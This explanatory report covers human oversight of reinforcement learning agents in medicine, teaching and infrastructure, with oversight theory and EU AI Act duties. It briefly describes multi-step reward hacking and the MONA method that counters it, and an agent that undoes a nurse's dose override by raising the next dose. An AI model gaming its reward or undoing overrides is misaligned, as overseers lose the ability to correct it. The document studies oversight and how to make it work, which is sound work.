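# Human oversight of reinforcement learning agents in high-stakes decisions

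## How reinforcement learning agents make decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers it receives after its actions. The agent observes a situation, acts, observes the result and acts again. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to make its total reward as large as possible. The method became famous through board games and video games. Researchers and companies now study or use it to recommend drug doses, steer lessons in teaching software, control traffic and defend computer networks.

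A wrong action in a high-stakes setting can do serious harm, so people want to be able to check a reinforcement learning agent and stop it. Human oversight covers checking the agent's goal, approving its behavior before release, understanding its choices, monitoring it, and taking decisions back from it. How well people can do any of this depends a good deal on how the agent makes its choices.

### States, actions and rewards

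A state is the situation as the agent receives it, and an action is whatever the agent can do there. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, applies these terms to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The state is the patient's condition, described by age, vital signs and laboratory results. The actions are amounts of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward usually has a short-term part, based on scores of how ill the patient is, and a long-term part, such as survival. The policy is the rule that either assigns one action to each state or gives each action a probability in that state, written π(a|s).

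The standard mathematics assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Patient data often violate this assumption because hospitals take measurements at irregular intervals, some measurements are missing, and nobody observes the course of the disease directly. A doctor at the bedside may therefore know something important that is missing from the agent's state, though the agent may use more laboratory values than the doctor can keep in mind.

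The agent's aim is to maximise the return, meaning the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards shrunk by a discount:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action taken at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

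The discount can determine what the agent does, so two hospitals that specify the same reward but different discounts could get quite different treatment. Suppose a dosing agent acts every four hours with a discount of 0.9. A reward for survival that arrives eighteen steps (three days) later counts for 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, of its full value. With a discount of 0.99, it counts for about 83%.

The action value, Q(s,a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It obeys a useful recursion:

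$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

The value of an action, Q, is the next reward plus the discounted value of what the agent does next, averaged over the possible outcomes. Many algorithms start with rough estimates of Q and, after each step, move the estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the following step. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. In either case, when there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network replaces the table, and a person can no longer read the agent's decision rule directly.

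### A two-step example

A reinforcement learning agent with a discount factor of 0.9 might have to choose between two actions. Action A earns a reward of 2 now and 1 at the next step, so it is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. Action B earns 0 now and 6 at the next step, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the agent picks it. An overseer who compares only the immediate rewards, 2 and 0, would override B in favour of A and lose 2.5 units of return.

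B's higher value isn't enough reason to leave the agent alone, because the 6 is a prediction. If the next reward after B is really 3, then B is worth 2.7 and the overseer was right to step in. The break-even point is about 3.2. The ranking also depends on the discount, and A comes out ahead when the discount is below 0.4. Finally, Q(s,a) is calculated on the assumption that the agent's policy will choose the later actions. If a second doctor reverses the plan before the next step, the 6 may never arrive, and the patient will have borne the drawbacks of B for nothing. To judge B, an overseer therefore needs to know where the 6 comes from and what has to happen for the patient to receive that benefit.

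*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a training method built around this gap. The agent optimises one step at a time, but its reward for each step includes an approval score from an overseer who has thought about the future. In the example, an overseer who understands what B leads to could give B an approval of 5.4 and A an approval of 0.9, and the agent would learn to take B. If the overseer saw no sense in B and gave it no approval, the agent would learn to take A. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward through a chain of actions that its designers would not have wanted. An agent trained this way gains nothing from a long strategy that its overseer cannot follow, but I expect it would also pass up good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate.

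### Learning by trial and learning from records

In the classic setting, an agent learns by trial and error. It has to exploit actions that have worked before but also explore actions it hasn't tried, since otherwise it would never find anything better. Exploration in a simulator uses only computing time, but each exploratory action is an experiment with real consequences when the agent is treating a patient or controlling a live power grid.

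Offline reinforcement learning avoids experimentation. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning from previously collected data without collecting more. A hospital's treatment records, for instance, contain long sequences of states, actions and outcomes, but only for treatments that doctors gave. If no doctor gave a certain kind of patient a very high dose, the agent must extrapolate its Q for that dose. Choosing the action with the highest Q then tends to favor actions whose values the agent has overestimated. Some newer algorithms therefore deliberately lower the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data.

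The distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods is separate from the one between online and offline learning. An on-policy method learns about the same policy that generates its data, so it needs fresh data each time the policy changes. An off-policy method learns about one policy, the target policy, from data produced by another, the behaviour policy. Learning a new dosing rule from doctors' past decisions is both off-policy and offline. An agent that practises in a simulator while reusing experience from earlier versions of itself is also off-policy, but it isn't offline because it keeps collecting new data.

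Off-policy learning and evaluation need coverage: the behaviour policy must at least occasionally have taken every action that the target policy might take. Given coverage, one standard way to estimate the value of the target policy is to reweight each recorded sequence by how much more likely it would have been under the target policy π than under the behaviour policy b:

$$\rho = \prod_{k} \frac{\pi(A_k \mid S_k)}{b(A_k \mid S_k)}$$

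These weights can become very large. If the target policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose the recorded action at each of ten steps, the patient's record gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a few such patients can determine the whole estimate. Perera and colleagues raise the related concern that an agent that beats clinicians in a retrospective simulation may have learned either better decisions or a complicated imitation of flawed records.

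### Language models as agents

Until a few years ago, most examples of reinforcement learning agents were game players, robots and controllers, but they now include many language-model agents. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls outside tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each round. Early versions relied mainly on prompting. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), more recent work trains the model itself, using worked examples and reinforcement learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this newer training as treating the model as a learnable policy that makes a sequence of decisions, whereas earlier training treated it as a generator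 of single answers.

The same definitions apply with small adjustments. In *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), the state includes the conversation so far and whatever the agent can see of its surroundings. An action is the model's complete response at one turn, which may include a command to a tool. The reward often comes only at the end, when a test shows whether the agent completed the task.

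### Why a sequence is harder to supervise than a prediction

Supervising a reinforcement learning agent is harder than supervising a program that reads X-rays, for several reasons that compound each other. The X-ray program makes one prediction per image, and a radiologist can compare each prediction with the eventual diagnosis. A mistake on one image has no effect on what the next image shows.

The effects of an agent's decisions can take a long time to appear. For example, the effect of a fluid dose on a patient's survival may take days to show, and by then the agent has made many more decisions. A person overseeing the agent has to judge each decision before its effects are known.

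Each action also changes the next situation. If an agent gives more fluid than the doctors did, it will then face patients who have had more fluid than any in the records. Good results on recorded cases are weak evidence of how well it will treat these patients. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024), a survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes a hypothetical forestry robot that manages the ten consecutive tasks it trained for and then starts to misbehave, which a test that ended at the tenth task would have missed.

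Training also involves credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions in a sequence caused the outcome. Zhang's survey finds that language-model agents now train on sequences of 10 to more than 100 turns. If the only reward comes at the end, the simplest methods assign the same credit to every turn, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Researchers have many partial remedies. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that combines credit for the whole episode with credit for the individual step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's own response was. In tests on simulated household tasks and online shopping, it had the highest average success rates of the methods compared. In medicine, Perera and colleagues describe a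 ventilator agent whose designers added intermediate rewards based on a standard score of illness severity, because survival alone was too sparse a signal. These rewards help the agent learn, but they add a second proxy for what the doctors want, which someone also has to check.

An agent's log may not show whether its decisions helped, however carefully an overseer reads it. Zhang gives a small proof of this, which can be illustrated with a medical example. Half of all patients have a condition that the log doesn't record. The agent treats exactly those patients, using a signal that is also missing from the log, and every patient recovers. In one possible world, the treated patients needed the treatment, and it would have done the others no harm. In another, the treated patients would have recovered anyway, and the treatment would have prevented the others from recovering. The average effect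 of treatment is +½ in the first world and −½ in the second, but the two logs are identical.

Zhang shows that a past decision can be checked by restoring the same state and running both actions from it under the same conditions. Developers of a software agent can sometimes do this by saving a copy of the environment, but doctors can't do it with a patient. The cleanest check is therefore unavailable in some of the settings where people most want it.

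Some agents continue to learn after they are deployed, so the policy running in June may differ from the one a committee approved in March, even though nobody has knowingly changed it.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

Retzlaff and colleagues describe high-stakes situations as ones where failures can directly harm people. This is a good start, but oversight needs a more precise definition. Three properties of a decision matter most: severity, or how bad the harm could be and how many people it could reach; reversibility, or whether a later action can undo the harm; and the time available for correction between the first sign of trouble and the harm. A decision is high-stakes when it could cause severe harm that people cannot reliably prevent or undo in the time they have.

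These properties can vary independently. An overdose of a vasopressor can be severe, but a nurse who notices quickly may be able to lower the dose. An agent that disconnects a hospital server during a cyberattack may leave people only seconds to object, though they may be able to reconnect the server later. A teaching agent does almost no harm by setting one exercise that is too hard. If it keeps steering a pupil toward easy material for a year, it may do harm that is difficult to repair, even though a teacher wouldn't have bothered to override any single choice. The stakes therefore depend partly on the agent's policy as a whole, and an overseer who rates each action separately will miss some of them.

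### Where people can enter

People can influence an agent long before it makes its first real decision. Retzlaff and colleagues divide an agent's life cycle into four phases: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. They use "human-in-the-loop" for human involvement across these phases, which is broader than the common meaning that a person approves each action before it happens.

During development, machine learning specialists define the problem by deciding what the state contains, which actions the agent can take and what earns reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the distinctive risks of reinforcement learning come more from this specification than from individual outputs, so checks have to begin here. An agent can earn a very high reward and still fail to do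 what people intended. The paper proposes that developers keep a "Reward Report" that records what the agent optimises, which alternatives they considered and why they chose these states, actions and rewards. The developers would update it as evidence from use comes in.

During learning, people who know the field can shape the policy directly. They can mark actions as good or bad, recommend actions, demonstrate the task, choose between two behaviours, or forbid some actions. People may also interrupt the agent, which complicates how it learns.

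In the evaluation phase of Retzlaff and colleagues' scheme, developers look for glitches that arose in training, while experts in the field judge whether individual decisions make sense and whether the agent's behaviour is coherent overall. They then decide whether to release the agent, send it back for more training, or return to development because the problem definition was wrong. The phases form a cycle, and most paths back to earlier phases start at evaluation.

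In deployment, customers and end users decide where and how to use the agent, and developers decide whether to freeze its policy, let it keep learning, or retrain it when conditions change. A frozen policy remains the one people evaluated, but it can perform worse as patients, roads or attackers change. An agent that keeps learning can adapt, but the earlier evaluation becomes less and less informative. I think retraining at intervals is the natural compromise, provided that people evaluate each new version.

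This division of labour is awkward because the end user is often the only person present when a deployed agent acts. Retzlaff and colleagues assume that end users know their own field but lack the expertise to decide whether a policy is correct and appropriate. A doctor using a dosing agent may be better placed to judge, since the doctor is also an expert in the field. But the doctor sees only one patient and one recommendation at a time, and in the two-step example the better action looked worse when viewed that way.

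## What makes human oversight effective

Having a doctor review a dosing agent's recommendations doesn't by itself make patients safer, because the doctor may not know what a dose is for or may have no working way to stop it. It helps to distinguish oversight from the other things people do with an agent before asking whether oversight works.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when they see a need, and oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the job. A nurse who happens to notice a strange dose helps the patient, but the hospital can't rely on someone noticing the next one.

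Overseeing an AI system is different from using it. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an emergency clinician uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans, while a senior radiologist oversees this work by auditing the diagnoses. One person can do both jobs, but they may conflict. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair rankings. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it.

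The line between oversight and engineering maintenance is less settled. Sterz and colleagues exclude engineering decisions from oversight even when the overseer makes them, whereas Gaube and colleagues count retraining a system whose performance has drifted as oversight. The purpose of the change seems the best way to decide. Retraining an agent to run on cheaper hardware is maintenance, but retraining it because it has begun to overdose small patients is oversight, since the aim is to reduce a risk.

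Giving training feedback is different from being able to stop or overrule a system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the person supplies data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) contrast an annotator who labels training examples with a manager who can overrule a hiring recommendation. The annotator may change the system's later behaviour but can't stop what it is doing now. The two roles are easy to confuse in reinforcement learning because an agent that is still training may also learn from a person's interruption.

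### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the agent's action can't take effect without their approval, and on the loop if the action goes ahead unless they step in. Baum and Laux compare the in-the-loop person to a gate and the on-the-loop person to a switch. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a doctor who is in the loop leaves the ward for an hour, the patient gets no new dose, but if the doctor is on the loop, the patient gets whatever the agent chooses. For a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, no new dose could well be the more dangerous default.

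The same person can have different oversight roles for different actions. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count such advance limits as on-the-loop control, along with periodic reviews that correct later behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes one such review, in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI and comment on its answers. Their comments can improve later answers, but students will already have read any bad ones.

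Requiring human approval before every action gives the strongest control, but it is slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such approval turns into rubber-stamping at high volume and considers it impossible for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. On-the-loop oversight, where a person monitors the agent and can intervene, scales better but needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. That distinction is hard to draw for a reinforcement learning agent, whose value may lie in doing something people wouldn't have done.

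Baum and Laux use the legal term "human oversight" only for a demanding kind of on-the-loop role. Here the term also covers a doctor who must approve each dose, provided the hospital has made the doctor responsible for preventing harm.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

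- Causal power: the overseer can change the system or its effects enough to make a difference.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

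A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it and the person knows of that action, is able to go through with it, and wants to. Someone who meets all of these conditions will nearly always prevent the harm, so the claim that they suffice is close to true by definition. The difficulty is in deciding how fully a person must meet them. Sterz and colleagues accept this and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, since people need different amounts of knowledge and control to oversee a factory robot than to oversee a university admissions tool. The account is most useful for finding out what has gone wrong, which is easier when considering what happens when each condition is missing.

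Suppose a nurse sees that an agent has set a vasopressor dose too high. She is alert, understands the danger and presses the stop button, but the signal never reaches the pump. She lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. An engineer can find it with a simple test, but pseudo-options created by management are harder to find. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, describes a Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The advisers also had too much work and too little training, so they lacked more than causal power. An agent that acts repeatedly can also undo an override. If it responds to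 a reduced dose by raising the next one, the nurse's override fails over the whole treatment even though it worked for one step.

An overseer who can't see what an action is for may lack only epistemic access. In the previous section's two-step example, action B pays off only later. A doctor whose screen shows only the dose can block B and wants to do the right thing, but can't tell a sound plan from a mistake without seeing the agent's forecast and how well the hospital's records support it. The doctor doesn't need perfect knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues don't require it.

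For self-control, they imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The controls work and the person is well trained and well-meaning, but the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was watching a television show on a phone. According to the EDPS, US crash investigators also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to keep the driver's attention on the road, which suggests that bad intentions alone don't explain the lapse. Job design matters in less dangerous work too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

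An overseer rewarded for throughput may have everything oversight requires except fitting intentions. For example, a reviewer might see that a dose is doubtful and be able to block it, but each block takes ten minutes and counts against a daily target. The EDPS interprets Australia's Robodebt scheme in roughly this way. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but managers set targets for volume, and many staff passed notices on without proper review. Those staff also lacked knowledge of the cases, because the targets gave them a reason not to look. Even without explicit targets, people tend to put their employer's interests first. The EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely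 to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also, on common philosophical accounts, the conditions for moral responsibility. They summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An organisation that gives an overseer a button that doesn't work therefore loses both its safeguard and any fair ground for blaming the overseer.

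### Hits and false alarms

The four conditions describe what an overseer needs, while hits and false alarms measure how well the overseer performs. A hit is stopping a harmful action, a miss is letting one through, and a false alarm is stopping an acceptable one. The hit rate H is the share of harmful actions stopped, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable actions stopped.

An overseer who blocks everything has a perfect hit rate, so H means little without F. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines them into two numbers:

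$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the overseer tells harmful actions from acceptable ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the overseer requires before intervening, and a negative value means the overseer intervenes readily. Training or better information may raise d′, while a stern memo about safety will probably only lower c.

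Suppose 10 of an agent's next 1,000 actions are harmful. The table compares two overseers with the same sensitivity, about 2.56, and different criteria.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Acceptable actions blocked (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 |
| −0.5 | 96% | 22% | 9.6 | 215 |

Even the first overseer is wrong in 99 of 108 interventions, because harmful actions are rare. The second stops 0.6 more harmful actions on average but blocks 116 more acceptable ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a harmful action is roughly 190 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, which may be true for some drug doses.

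*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a real trade-off of this kind, although the overseers were language models and half of the work they checked was flawed. When they received a detailed record of how the work was done, their misses fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, that is 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the record was worth providing only if a miss was at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

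To count hits and false alarms, someone must know which actions were harmful. Researchers know this when they plant the errors themselves. On a hospital ward they often don't, because the log may look the same whether the treatment helped or not.

### Harm from a run of acceptable actions

These measures also assume that harm comes from individual actions. Suppose a dosing agent gives 200 ml more fluid at every four-hour step than the doctor would have given. No single difference seems worth an override, but after three days the patient has received an extra 3.6 litres. An overseer who judged each action correctly on its own could still miss the excess.

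*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings when the slot is taken or the request looks minor. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares a great deal about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but it isn't visible in any single refusal.

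This example does not refute the four conditions if they are applied to the right risk. The research leader had epistemic access to each refusal but not to the actual harm, which was the neglect of students. The leader also needed causal power over the rule that produced the refusals, because reversing one refusal leaves the pattern in place. For a long run of actions, then, the conditions suffice only if the overseer can see totals and trends and can change the policy, and an approval screen for single actions allows neither.

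A pattern may become visible only after it has done harm. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to write down in advance the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should respect and the conditions under which it must call a person. People then inspect what the agent did and revise these instructions. In the fluid example, a rule that alerts a doctor when the extra fluid reaches one litre would fire after 20 hours. The weakness is that someone has to think of tracking that total. If nobody does, the first patients are harmed before anyone learns to watch it.

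Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among people who correct single outputs in real time, people who study aggregate behaviour over days or weeks, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. A bedside doctor can't do all of this, so a hospital that relies on the doctor alone can't reliably catch harms that emerge slowly.

### Tracking and tracing

Another account of control focuses less on the operator. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, since the person may merely press a button when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

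Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the factual side with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well. When people examined how it worked, they found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

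One usable test for a reinforcement learning agent is whether its state includes the facts that should affect its decisions. Suppose a patient has refused aggressive treatment. If the refusal isn't part of the agent's state, the agent can't adjust the dose in response to it, however high its reward. A hospital could add the refusal to the state and the reward, or not use the agent for such patients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for the second approach when they suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists.

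Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It fails if these two kinds of understanding belong to different people. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

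The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about a particular system. An emergency brake may track the reasons of the people who designed it, although no overseer could intervene in time. Conversely, a doctor who catches every bad dose effectively oversees an agent that tracks almost no human reasons. Tracking can still hold for the agent and doctor together, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the human operators in the system. But the doctor then supplies all of the moral sensitivity, which is demanding, especially on a night shift. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes the general difference as one between a causal connection and a looser alignment of the system's behaviour with people's reasons and goals.

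It is often unclear which reasons a system should track. A self-driving car may respond well to every pedestrian and still ignore its owner's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues call such long-range reasons "distal", and the correspondence agent failed to track one of them. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp objects that if some reasons apply to everyone, such as a reason to make the world better, then tracking them can't show who controls the system. Baum and colleagues respond by tying reasons to roles, so that the agent tracks what its user owes to students as their supervisor. They accept that this limits their account to cases where someone holds such a role. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions.

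### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and argued that laws requiring oversight may do harm if the conditions for good oversight are so hard to meet.

Green starts from the premise that people often can't catch an algorithm's mistakes, although oversight policies assume they can. Sterz and colleagues, who are more hopeful, summarise the same research in similar terms. People miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, but they also override correct outputs. Training and confidence scores have helped in some studies and not in others. Organisations also often buy these systems to improve on the same people they then ask to supervise them. Working conditions are usually worse than those in a laboratory. The University of Michigan's Ford School,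 in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), quotes Green's observation that overseers are on a tight schedule and have many cases to review.

The next premise is that requiring human oversight makes courts and agencies more willing to accept flawed algorithms. If a court or agency allows a doubtful algorithm only because a person will check it, and that person can't, the safeguard has helped bring the algorithm into use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), one of Green's cases, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, relying in part on the judges' discretion and on written warnings about the score's limits.

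Finally, blame shifts to the overseer. The agency chose the algorithm and the vendor built it, but the person who accepted its output appears to have made the mistake. After face recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man in 2020, the city's police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detectives may well have been careless, but that does not explain why the department gave them an unreliable tool and expected them to correct its errors.

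Green concludes that a promise of human oversight shouldn't count in an algorithm's favour until there is evidence that the oversight works. This doesn't mean that governments should remove people from decisions. Green proposes a two-stage procedure instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical support for any human oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. A hospital that wanted to use a dosing agent might have to show in a trial that its doctors stop bad doses without blocking many good ones. However, a private hospital has no obvious democratic body to ask for approval, and an ethics committee is a weaker substitute.

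Sterz and colleagues reply that the failures of oversight aren't a reason to abandon it. They cite studies in which people found automated systems' errors, and designs that help. In one such design, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This made joint decisions more accurate on some tasks. The reply refutes the claim that oversight always fails, but Green claims only that it often does. If oversight works only under certain conditions, somebody has to show that those conditions hold, which is close to what Green demands.

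Green's procedure allows a hospital to rely on a night doctor if it can show that the doctor's oversight is effective. This answers the objection that public review is too slow to stop a dose at three in the morning. The remaining disagreement is over whether the evidence must come before deployment, and Green seems right that it should when the stakes are high. The EDPS takes a compatible view, that oversight should "complement, not compensate for" a system's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning makes the requirement harder to meet, because evidence about how well doctors oversee one policy may not apply after the agent has been retrained.

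### Who feels responsible

Whether it is right to blame an overseer depends partly on what the overseer could have done, and decision support can change that. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how such support affects how responsible overseers feel. Its 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each, the drone got into trouble, an alarm sounded and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

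Participants with a single available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they knew less and had less influence on the crash. There was no significant difference between participants with two, four and six actions. In the first nine rounds, the single-action group was also more accurate than every other group, with no significant difference among the rest. The support therefore made flights measurably safer only when it left the overseer only one action to choose, which the drone could have carried out by itself. Participants could still reject that action, but this would not have saved the drone, and across all groups people rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

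The participants were online volunteers with little or no experience of drones, and nothing real was at stake, so professional overseers might feel differently. Faas and colleagues take the results as a sign that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The final round could also mean that having a choice makes people feel more responsible even when they can't affect the outcome. Nobody could have prevented the crash in that round, so on Sterz and colleagues' account nobody had the causal power to be responsible for it, yet people offered a choice of useless actions felt more responsible than people offered only one.

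## What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its oversight duties don't apply yet. A hospital or school therefore has to work out whether its agent is high-risk and, if so, when the duties begin.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the EU AI Act and needs an outside assessment. Or its intended use may be one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The draft isn't binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected final guidelines by the end of 2026.

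| Agent | Basis for high-risk status | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching agent that evaluates learning | Annex III, education | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in road traffic, utilities or critical digital infrastructure | Annex III, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Dosing agent that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Annex I, product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Agent used solely for cybersecurity | Usually none | None |

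The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set both dates. The Annex III duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

An agent already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later units of the same type and model. A private clinic could buy a dosing agent in 2031 that never had to meet the duties if the maker sold the first unit on 1 August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

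It is hard to say when the design of a learning agent has changed, because retraining can replace the whole policy while leaving the code, inputs and available actions the same. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a system that keeps learning after its release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in the original one. This exemption would not cover an agent that is free to learn anything from its patients.

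Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including those that use the results to steer learning. An agent that marks each answer and then picks the next exercise fits this description well. The case is less clear for an agent that picks exercises based on clicks and time on the page. It may steer a pupil just as strongly, but its provider could argue that it doesn't evaluate learning. A provider can also argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before release.

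For infrastructure, Annex III covers only safety components. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, lists the sectors as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the Omnibus, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or is one whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely to improve performance or efficiency don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

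An agent that sets traffic lights to shorten queues would seem to be high-risk if it could turn conflicting lights green at the same time, because its failure would endanger people. If separate hardware makes conflicting greens impossible, the agent's worst failure may be a traffic jam, and the city could argue that the agent isn't high-risk. A technical safeguard could then remove the legal duty to have a person oversee the agent.

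Components intended solely for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says the Commission's draft guidelines contain the same exclusion, but notes that a system outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as an aircraft or rail system.

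The cybersecurity exclusion may not hold. A recital helps interpret a law but can't override its articles, and the paragraph on dangerous failures that the Omnibus added to Article 6 makes no exception for cybersecurity. An agent that can disconnect a hospital's servers or a water company's pumps could endanger people by mistake, even if its only purpose is to stop attackers. If the exclusion holds, the AI Act doesn't require human oversight for some of the agents that leave people the least time to react.

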